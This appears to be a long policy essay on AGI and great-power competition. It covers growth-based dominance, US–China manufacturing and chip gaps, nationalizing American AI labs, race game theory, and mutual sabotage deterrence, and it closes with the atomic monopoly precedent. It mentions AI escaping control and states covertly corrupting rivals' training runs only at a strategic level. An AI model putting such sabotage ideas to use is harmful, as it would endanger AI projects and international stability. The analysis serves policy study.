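Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. AGI could change this if AI and robots could do nearly all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more robot workers, which would produce more output, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this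 much.

The essay represents accelerating growth with this formula:

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

Here *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. An economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose country A starts with twice the output of country B, and they neither trade nor copy each other. A is 11 times as large as B once A has grown tenfold, and 101 times as large once A has grown a hundredfold.

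The result depends on how unequal the countries are at the start. If A began 10% larger than B, A would be only twice B's size after growing tenfold. Two rivals of similar size could therefore grow enormously and still check each other.

Trade makes it harder for one country to dominate, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country has to start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

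Forethought thinks AI might lift the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share can't grow eightfold because it is already 25%, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's grew eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73%.

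That would take time as well as better AI. Forethought values the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) at about $400 trillion, and estimates that capital might double in about a year just after AGI. Suppose the United States owns a quarter of it and reaches AGI 6.5 months before anyone else, while other countries' capital stays the same. Its share would rise only from 25% to 33% before the others started growing similarly. To pass half within 6.5 months, American capital would have to double about every four months. The essay's author now considers very rapid doubling more plausible, because a software explosion might produce AI far beyond AGI before the industrial phase began.

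### What could stop it?

No country can currently make everything it needs for rapid growth. If the American government stopped trading, it would have to reproduce ASML's machines, among much else, before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it might accept the loss, separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

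Copying is a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies that others had developed. A government can try to guard AI model weights, but a company that buys an advanced robot can take it apart to learn how to copy it.

American AI would also need foreign factories. In one of the essay's examples, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing machines to build better robots, which then build the next generation there. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new industrial economy would be too, even if all the best AI were American.

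In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter said that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the people who knew the secrets. Even a small country might then outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and faced no military attack or strong trade embargo. Replacing those people is a good reason to expect fewer leaks from laboratories, but foreigners could still study the products they buy.

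Growth would eventually slow as technology approached its physical limits, and followers could then catch up. A leader might prevent this by claiming new resources first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. A country with 90% of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming 90% of that energy, but it is unclear whether rivals would let it.

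Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The allies would have to trust that the United States would not later impose similar controls on them.

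### How the United States and China compare

China is far ahead in most physical industries, while American companies are far ahead in AI chips. The manufacturing figures are the World Bank's, as given by Aris (2026) in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*. The electricity data come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) by Ember, an energy think tank. The robot data come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), and the chip estimate comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

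| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing | About 17% | About 28% |
| Electricity demand in 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 4,536 | 10,573 |
| Increase in electricity demand in 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 131 | 503 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
| AI chip production in 2026 (United States = 100) | 100 | 1–2 |

China's share of global manufacturing has more than tripled since 2004, while the American share has fallen from 22%. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) reports a United Nations projection that the American share will reach 11% by 2030. But the United States, the eurozone and Japan together have about 37%, compared with China's 28%. A coalition of the three could therefore match China in factories, which the United States could not do alone.

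The difference in electricity is even larger. China generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Its demand grew in 2025 by the equivalent of about 57 gigawatts of continuous power, enough for almost eight of the 7.4-gigawatt national projects that Berg and Ho imagined. The American increase would have been enough for two. These figures show how quickly each country's power system is growing, but the governments could not simply give that electricity to a new project, because homes, factories and existing data centres are already using it.

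China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States and already had around two million in operation, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Most of these robots repeat a narrow set of movements and could not build copies of themselves, so they matter more as evidence that China has the suppliers and engineers to mass-produce better ones. Chinese manufacturers made 55% of the robots installed there in 2025.

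### Can China make its own advanced chips?

China is still far from producing enough AI chips to replace American ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its output was 1–4% of the American level in 2025 and expect only 1–2% in 2026. Chinese production could be growing even as that percentage falls, because American companies are increasing theirs so quickly. The American lead also depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips.

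China's largest obstacle is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and export rules have kept them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made advanced chips for Huawei with older machines that print some layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

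If China makes 2% as many chips as the United States, its output must grow 50-fold relative to American output to catch up. If American production doubled every year and Chinese production quadrupled, this would take between five and six years. That would be far too slow to matter in a software explosion, but fast enough to matter in an industrial takeoff lasting a decade.

For now, China's advantage in electricity does little to relieve its shortage of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. The United States can obtain chips but may struggle to connect them to the grid. If China solved its manufacturing problem before the United States solved its power problem, the compute gap could close quickly.

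### Can a state build faster than private companies?

Nationalizing the AI laboratories would not give Washington control of power plants, transformer factories or construction companies. A government that wanted faster industrial growth would have to direct those too, but it could do so without merging the companies. In 1942, the US government stopped civilian car production, and the carmakers switched to tanks, trucks and aircraft parts while remaining separate companies.

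A government could try to shorten many of the delays in powering data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new data centres in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive. A state could override local opposition, build transmission lines and reserve scarce equipment for AI. But it could not immediately increase the supply of equipment, so other customers would wait longer.

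The Chinese government already has more power to do this because it can speed up permits, overrule local objections and direct capital towards national goals. The IFR credits China's growth in robotics to a national strategy begun about ten years ago. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes the Communist Party as firmly in command of the country's technology companies and considers the stability of that relationship one of China's competitive advantages.

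However, private companies have put far more money into AI than the US government has. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in 2025, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. He warns that heavy-handed intervention could slow innovation and make other countries less willing to rely on American technology. If nationalization drove investors away, the government would have to replace their money before it could build anything extra.

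Companies can also find ways around bottlenecks. Many American developers install gas turbines beside their data centres instead of waiting for a grid connection, which can save a year or more. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can order state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Yet a data centre there takes about 22 months, only two months less than in the United States.

Europe has been slower to build. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for large AI computing centres. That month, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running an estimated 100,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction of the European centres had not begun more than a year after the Commission announced the programme.

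State direction in China has coincided with rapid growth in robots and electricity, but much less success in advanced chips. The government has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, while American technology companies are spending over four times as much on computing clusters this year. One explanation for the uneven results is that a state can quickly expand production of things its industries already know how to make, but cannot make a technical breakthrough happen on schedule. Export controls have also held back Chinese chipmakers, so comparing chips with robots and electricity is not entirely fair.

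Merging the American laboratories could also help by limiting how much other countries gain from American AI. Forethought expects foreign manufacturers to capture much of the benefit if several companies compete to sell AI services abroad. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices or refuse sales that would help a rival copy its technology. But the government could restrict exports without a merger, and in either case some customers would turn to Chinese AI.

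### American software against Chinese construction

Suppose the United States and China start with the same number of general-purpose robots, but better AI makes each American robot four times as productive as a Chinese one. Both countries improve their software at the same rate, so that ratio stays the same. The number of American robots doubles every 12 months, while the number of Chinese robots doubles every eight months because China builds factories and power plants faster.

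If *a* and *c* are the American and Chinese doubling times in months, China's total robot output overtakes America's after:

*months = log₂(starting American advantage) ÷ (1/c − 1/a)*

With a doubling time of 8 months against its rival's 12, China gains 1/24 of a doubling each month. Its rival's fourfold advantage is two doublings, so China overtakes after 48 months. The table shows how different policies could change this timing.

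| What changes? | Starting American advantage | American doubling time | Chinese doubling time | When does China overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 to 1 | 12 months | 8 months | After 4 years |
| China copies half of the software advantage | 2 to 1 | 12 months | 8 months | After 2 years |
| An American merger increases the software advantage | 16 to 1 | 12 months | 8 months | After 8 years |
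| The United States builds somewhat faster | 4 to 1 | 10 months | 8 months | After 6 years and 8 months |
| The United States builds as fast as China | 4 to 1 | 8 months | 8 months | Never |
| A chip shortage slows China | 4 to 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Never |

A merger that increased the software advantage from fourfold to 16-fold would keep the United States ahead for four more years, provided that China did not merge its own companies or copy the improvements. Building as fast as China would preserve the original fourfold advantage indefinitely. If growth lasted long enough, the power to mobilize industry could therefore help the United States more than a merger, even though it would not increase the software lead.

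In the original example, the United States would start with a four-to-one advantage, but China would overtake it after four years and be 16 times ahead after 12. If dominance required a 16-fold advantage, there would be two rival states for those 12 years.

The example leaves out an important American advantage. Better AI could also design better factories, which would shorten the time needed to build more robots. If that reduced the American doubling time to eight months, China would never catch up. But making each robot's AI four times as capable might not quadruple its output, because the robot would still have to wait for materials and move heavy objects.

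Allied factories could also delay a Chinese lead. Adding the eurozone and Japan would roughly double the American manufacturing base. If their robots used American AI and multiplied at the American rate, China would need about two more years to take the lead. But those factories would belong to other countries, so the United States could use the combined advantage against China only as long as those countries cooperated.

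## Would a rival state answer with its own project, or with sabotage?

If the United States merged its AI companies, China could cancel much of the resulting lead by pooling its own companies' chips, or it could try to disable the American project before it succeeded. China's leaders would have to choose without knowing what Washington meant to do with its AI.

### How a defensive merger can look like a bid for dominance

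Suppose the US government merges the country's AI laboratories, mainly to keep out spies and make time for safety tests. It moves the researchers to a guarded site, classifies their work and stops selling the newest models. Officials in Beijing would see the same steps if Washington were preparing to overpower China. They would also have less evidence to judge by, because Chinese engineers could no longer test the newest American models.

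This is a security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that states assume the worst when they can't tell a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Sarah Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Kreps argues that AI makes the problem worse. Outsiders can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. A government can also use the same AI to repair flaws in its own software or to exploit flaws in someone else's.

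Some American advocates have made the hostile interpretation easier to believe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the phrase implied a similar fate for China.

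China could copy the American project, steal from it, attack it or bargain over it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* suggests that China might hinder the American effort or launch a similar one, and that it might strike first in extreme circumstances, if it thought the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. China could also combine these responses. If its own project were nine months behind and an attack stopped the American one for six months, the gap would shrink to three.

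Washington might then take China's response as proof that it was right to merge its companies. Both governments could end up spending more and testing less, even if both wanted only security.

### Would China speed up?

In Forethought's analysis, a longer lead could let the United States slow down later. If the United States alone merged its AI companies and its lead grew to 13.5 months, it could pause for seven months and still be as far ahead as it is today. But if China merged its companies too, the same pause would leave the United States slightly behind.

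China might also merge its companies faster and more efficiently, which could shrink the American lead. Or it might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought tentatively guesses that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries and would not significantly improve America's chances of reaching AGI first.

That guess rests on judgement, and it assumes that China could develop AI faster than it does now. If a shortage of chips already limits Chinese developers, a merger might not speed them up much, but it could give Beijing more reason to steal or sabotage. If the Chinese government has not made AGI a priority, an American national project could persuade it to do so.

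### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

China's official plans put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching AGI first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI.

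Some evidence suggests that China has greater ambitions. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023, the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chinese companies are more explicit than the government. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described AGI as a step towards superintelligence.

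These documents fit at least two explanations. Chinese leaders may believe that power comes from spreading AI through factories, hospitals and the army, so they see little value in reaching AGI first. Or they may want AGI but lack the chips to compete for it, and so emphasize what they can do now. In the second case, China's interest in racing would grow as its chip supply improved. A secret programme would not appear in public plans, though it would need many of the scarce chips that Chinese companies also want.

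Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps, considers whether China might choose to be a fast follower. It would let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them through espionage, and expect to use the technology better than they did. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy research China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI developed by a private company.

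An American merger could undermine this strategy. If the merged project had better security, its research would be harder to copy, and Chinese leaders could no longer take comfort in the separation between the laboratories and the government. China might be unwilling to follow a military project, even if it had been content to follow private companies.

### When is racing the rational choice?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the decision to a game between two identical countries. Each simultaneously chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

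The winner receives *A*, and the other country receives *B*, its gain from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as an AI escaping control, someone misusing AI to make weapons, or a war between great powers.

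A country that accelerates while its rival does not improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*. Racing is therefore always the better choice for each country if:

*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the game becomes a coordination game, and neither country wants to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back.

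If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one case with a cost below 16 and one with a cost above it.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the slower |
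| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the cost of accelerating is 10, each country can raise its payoff from 60 to 66 by breaking an agreement to go slowly, so the agreement would probably fail. If the cost is 30, breaking the agreement would lower the payoff to 46. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate would still do better by accelerating too, because it would get 30 instead of 14. Fear that the other will accelerate could therefore be enough to cause a race that neither country wanted.

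The same payoffs show how much trust a country needs before it will hold back. Restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival also holds back is greater than:

*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) ÷ c*

With a loss of 30, each government would need to be 53% confident in the other (16 ÷ 30). With a loss of 20 it would need to be 80% confident, and with a loss of 100 only 16%. Better ways of checking what a rival is doing are therefore most useful when the danger is moderate, because governments would need little reassurance to avoid a near-certain catastrophe.

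A merger could change the game even if nobody's opinion of the danger changed. Suppose both countries now have national projects that can accelerate much more sharply, so that a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one falls from 30% to 10%. The gain from accelerating alone doubles from 16 to 32. With a cost of 30, the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The same could happen if national control made it easier to turn AGI into military power, which would increase the difference between *A* and *B*.

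Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any of them. Let *p* be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. While they wait, each country earns *C* per round if both are cautious, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country has to stick to one pace until AGI arrives, caution is stable when:

*C − F > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c)*

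With a cost of 10, the last bracket is 6. If there is a 10% chance of AGI each year, the yearly payoff from caution has to be only about 0.7 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to be 6 higher. Cooperation is therefore harder when governments think AGI is close, which is also when they are most likely to nationalize their companies.

A cautious country may well earn less in the short term than one that accelerates, since better models attract customers. Countries could still cooperate if each threatened to accelerate permanently once the other did. This threat can work when AGI seems unlikely in any one round and both countries earn more if both are cautious than if both accelerate. But it is useless if neither country can tell when the other has accelerated.

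The model assumes that the two countries have the same payoffs, information and opinion of the risks. But Washington might think *c* is 10 while Beijing thinks it is 30. Beijing would then want an agreement that Washington had reason to break. The model also assumes that one country's acceleration creates the entire danger, and that winning is better than following. If a fast follower gained more than the leader, as Mueller thinks China might expect to, neither country would have a reason to accelerate.

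A later model by Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, which means each country prefers sabotage whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition can encourage cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so whether long races have this effect depends on what the players can do to each other. In both models, cooperation becomes possible if the shared dangers are large enough. In Root's model, these dangers are misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

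### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of mutual sabotage might also prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this and hold back.

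TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were close to superintelligence, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to respond similarly if an American monopoly on power were imminent. Putin has little chance of building superintelligence first, so even a state that could not compete might be able to block another's project.

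A rival state could start by secretly corrupting a training run so that the model came out worse than expected, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or power plants. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this system of threats may be the default, meaning that states could drift into it without agreeing to it. It adds that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other was doing.

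If MAIM worked, nationalization could leave two rival states even if one of them was a year ahead. The follower could have a worse model as long as it had a reliable way to stop the leader from completing the last step.

#### Why one project is an easier target

A merger would make sabotage more useful to a rival state. If the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest domestic competitor, destroying the leader's main cluster sets the United States back about two months. An attack that shut down a merged project for six months would set the country back the full six months, because no other American laboratory could take over.

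Suppose China wants to stop all frontier AI development in the United States, and each attack has a 60% chance of success. If five companies are working separately and the attacks are independent, the chance that all five attacks succeed is about 8%. If the companies were merged into one project at a single site, the chance would be 60%. Even if better defences halved that to 30%, the merged project would be almost four times as likely to be stopped as the five companies.

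This calculation exaggerates the difference if all five companies use the same chips or software, because one flaw could then disable them all. A merged project could also copy its model weights to several sites and train at more than one of them, although splitting up its chips would lose some of the speed it gained by pooling them.

A national project would also be easier to identify. Chinese officials watching five companies have to guess which one is about to make a breakthrough and whether it is working for the military. With one state project, they would know where to look. But they would also know that attacking it meant attacking the US government directly, so they might expect a stronger response.

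#### Detection, hardening and escalation

Sabotage has to come at the right time. If China attacks too early, it risks a war over ordinary research, but if it waits too long, the United States may already have the AI that China feared. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but satellites couldn't detect a new algorithm that makes existing chips ten times as useful. In an intelligence explosion, the two countries might look evenly matched until a few weeks before one pulled far ahead.

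Spies might provide the missing warning. Interviews by Harris and Harris suggest that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the leading American laboratories. But one of the main reasons for a national project is to keep those spies out. If the project succeeded in this, China would lose the evidence that might have persuaded it to wait.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. A rival frightened by a well-defended national project would have as much reason to act as before, but fewer options milder than a missile strike.

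*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, argues that MAIM's threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country could strike hard enough without using nuclear weapons. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. If the essay is right, the leader might ignore the threat and continue, or the follower might try a limited attack that provoked a war without stopping the project.

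Escalation would depend partly on how desperate the attacker was. Suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a 20% chance of leading to China's subjugation and that an attack would halve it. If they consider a major war equally bad, they would accept up to a 10% chance of causing one. If a merger raised the chance of subjugation to 60%, and an attack would still halve it, they would accept up to a 30% chance of war. Stronger defences could bring that limit back down to 10% by making the attack less likely to work. The temptation to attack would therefore be greatest if a government announced a merger before protecting the data centres.

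Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these objections. They present physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. They also propose building data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. They say they are describing a situation states are likely to find themselves in, not urging anyone to attack. That answers the charge of recklessness, but the situation could just as easily be unstable as stable.

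The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* disputes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can remain in a stalemate because each can destroy the other, whereas the first state to reach AGI might keep its advantage almost indefinitely. A government that feared its rival would get there first might rush to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system. The threat of sabotage could add to the rush, since a project that finishes quickly spends less time exposed to attack.

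#### Making an attack less worthwhile

Mueller groups the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection includes hiding facilities, strengthening them, and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It works without anyone having to believe a promise or threat, but a government must pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can target whichever weak point remains. It may also fail to deter very cheap attacks, possibly including cyberattacks, because even a small chance of success may make them worth trying.

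A state can credibly threaten to retaliate for a missile strike on a data centre. The threat is less credible when nobody can prove who corrupted a training run, or even that anyone did. The victim could mistake sabotage for an engineering failure, or the reverse. If a national project's largest training run failed during a crisis, its leaders would be under great pressure to decide which had happened.

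*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive a period in which someone else is ahead, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. This approach would favour several well-protected laboratories over one very large site, and if it worked, falling behind would seem less catastrophic.

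### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for an American race to superintelligence should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous. The case holds only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments are rational and well informed enough to know this. But a rational and well-informed Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its survival.

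They identify three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, though this contradicts the argument for racing. The project might stay secret, though they think this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or China might believe it could win the race, in which case the United States could not be sure of victory.

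The last exception is a problem for anyone who wants nationalization to produce American dominance. A merger that extended the American lead from six months to more than a year would make the United States more likely to win, but it would also persuade Chinese leaders that they could no longer catch up. They might then decide to attack instead of competing. A close race would be less likely to provoke an attack, though it might encourage both countries to neglect safety.

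Katzke and Futerman think China would have options between surrender and nuclear war. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would limit its response. They note that China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but that its recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on that policy.

Even a country that won would face two more dangers. It could lose control of an AI assumed to be strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces, and if it kept control, the people in charge of the AI would have enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it thinks others will. This has the same structure as the coordination game with a cost of 30. They also think a superintelligence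 project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, which would make an agreement easier to check. Kreps's description of hidden progress suggests otherwise, and a project built by merging commercial laboratories would at first look much like those laboratories.

Their argument depends on the assumption that AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage. In the same collection as Kreps, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming first strike would be very complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver warheads. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, they would have less reason to attack an American project, and Washington would have less reason to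 rush one.

Mueller points out that war depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so they could start one over a superweapon that would never have worked. Fearon himself allows that AGI might improve missile defence or targeting enough to drive more nuclear arms racing. China might therefore respond to an American national project by building more warheads and submarines, which would be slower but safer than bombing a data centre. The larger arsenal would preserve a bipolar balance even if China never caught up in AI.

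### Could faster progress steady relations?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when every government knows that powerful AI may be coming but none knows how close its rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments avoid mistakes by simulating how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade.

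Kreps proposes that governments and companies build their own simulation tools, rather than share a single world system, but agree on common ways of testing them and presenting the results. If American and Chinese tools made similar forecasts about a crisis, leaders on both sides would at least start from similar expectations. She acknowledges that the tools could also repeat the same mistaken assumptions, and that leaders might trust them too much.

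Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the size of training runs and information about new models. She also welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models because outsiders can inspect them. A secret national project would hide much of this information, so her case for acceleration does not support the kind of merger Aschenbrenner describes.

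Rapid progress could also make any remaining information less useful. If Chinese intelligence takes three months to assess an American model and capability doubles every month, American AI will be eight times as capable by the time the assessment is finished. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so the acceleration she has in mind could still leave governments years to adjust.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, expects a much quicker and more dangerous transition. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would be able to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition already leads developers to cut corners, noting that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. In his view, a state that thought its nuclear deterrent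 was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Shortening the period of uncertainty would not help if leaders came to fear this sooner and had less time to check whether they were right.

### The "Two Moonshots" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how Americans might react if China moved first. Participants advised the US president in meetings led by a simulated national security adviser. At the start, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for direct government support.

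Participants often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules. They also discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Much of this support could go to private companies, so matching the Chinese effort did not necessarily require nationalization.

The participants disagreed about how aggressive to be, largely because they disagreed about what AGI would do. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct Chinese progress. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage took aggressive options more seriously, even if they might destabilize relations, and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures.

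These divisions resemble the choice in the game by Abraham and colleagues. Participants who thought *A* was much larger than *B* wanted to race, while those who thought *c* was large wanted to cooperate. But the game assumes that each country has a single view of the payoffs, and the exercise suggests that a country's own advisers might disagree about them. The participants also could not tell whether the Chinese timetable was realistic or whether the American company had built AGI, so the president might have to choose before anyone knew what the payoffs were.

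Six short discussions are weak evidence of what a government would do. According to RAND's Rich Girven, each exercise in the series lasts two hours. The series had reached 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. He describes its aim as preparedness, not prediction. The players didn't have to live with the consequences of their decisions or persuade Congress to pay for them.

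Two Moonshots also reverses the situation an American merger would create. Its participants were all advising an American president on how to respond to a Chinese national project. Chinese leaders might reason the same way about an American project, but they would have fewer chips to match it with, and so more reason to consider theft or sabotage.

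## What happened after the United States built the atomic bomb under state control?

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for what a national AI project might do to the balance of power. The US government controlled the whole American effort and was the only government with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union built its own. Even during those years, Washington could not dictate terms to the Soviets.

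### The Manhattan Project

American work on the bomb drew heavily on British research. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that a bomb was feasible, and Britain shared the report with American scientists. In 1942 the US Army brought the laboratories, factories and contractors under one command, the Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves.

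In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin describes the Manhattan Project as a joint effort of the United States, Britain and Canada, although the United States controlled the finished weapons. The project took three and a half years, and no country has built a bomb faster since. Its teams tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more the following month.

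The government had no rival atomic companies to merge. Private contractors built and ran many of the plants, but none had its own bomb programme. The precedent therefore can't show how much a merger speeds up development, though it can show what a state can do with a monopoly and how other states respond.

### Too few bombs to dictate terms

The Department of Energy (1993) gives the official size of the American stockpile. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, an environmental group's estimate, has higher numbers, but both sources show a very small arsenal in the first three years.

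| Year | Warheads, Department of Energy | Warheads, NRDC | Official total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

Few Americans knew these figures. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Even military planners had to guess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes one plan that assumed many bombs would be ready immediately, though the stockpile held only nine.

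The United States would also have struggled to deliver its bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the years of American nuclear monopoly, reports that until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and that these had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target.

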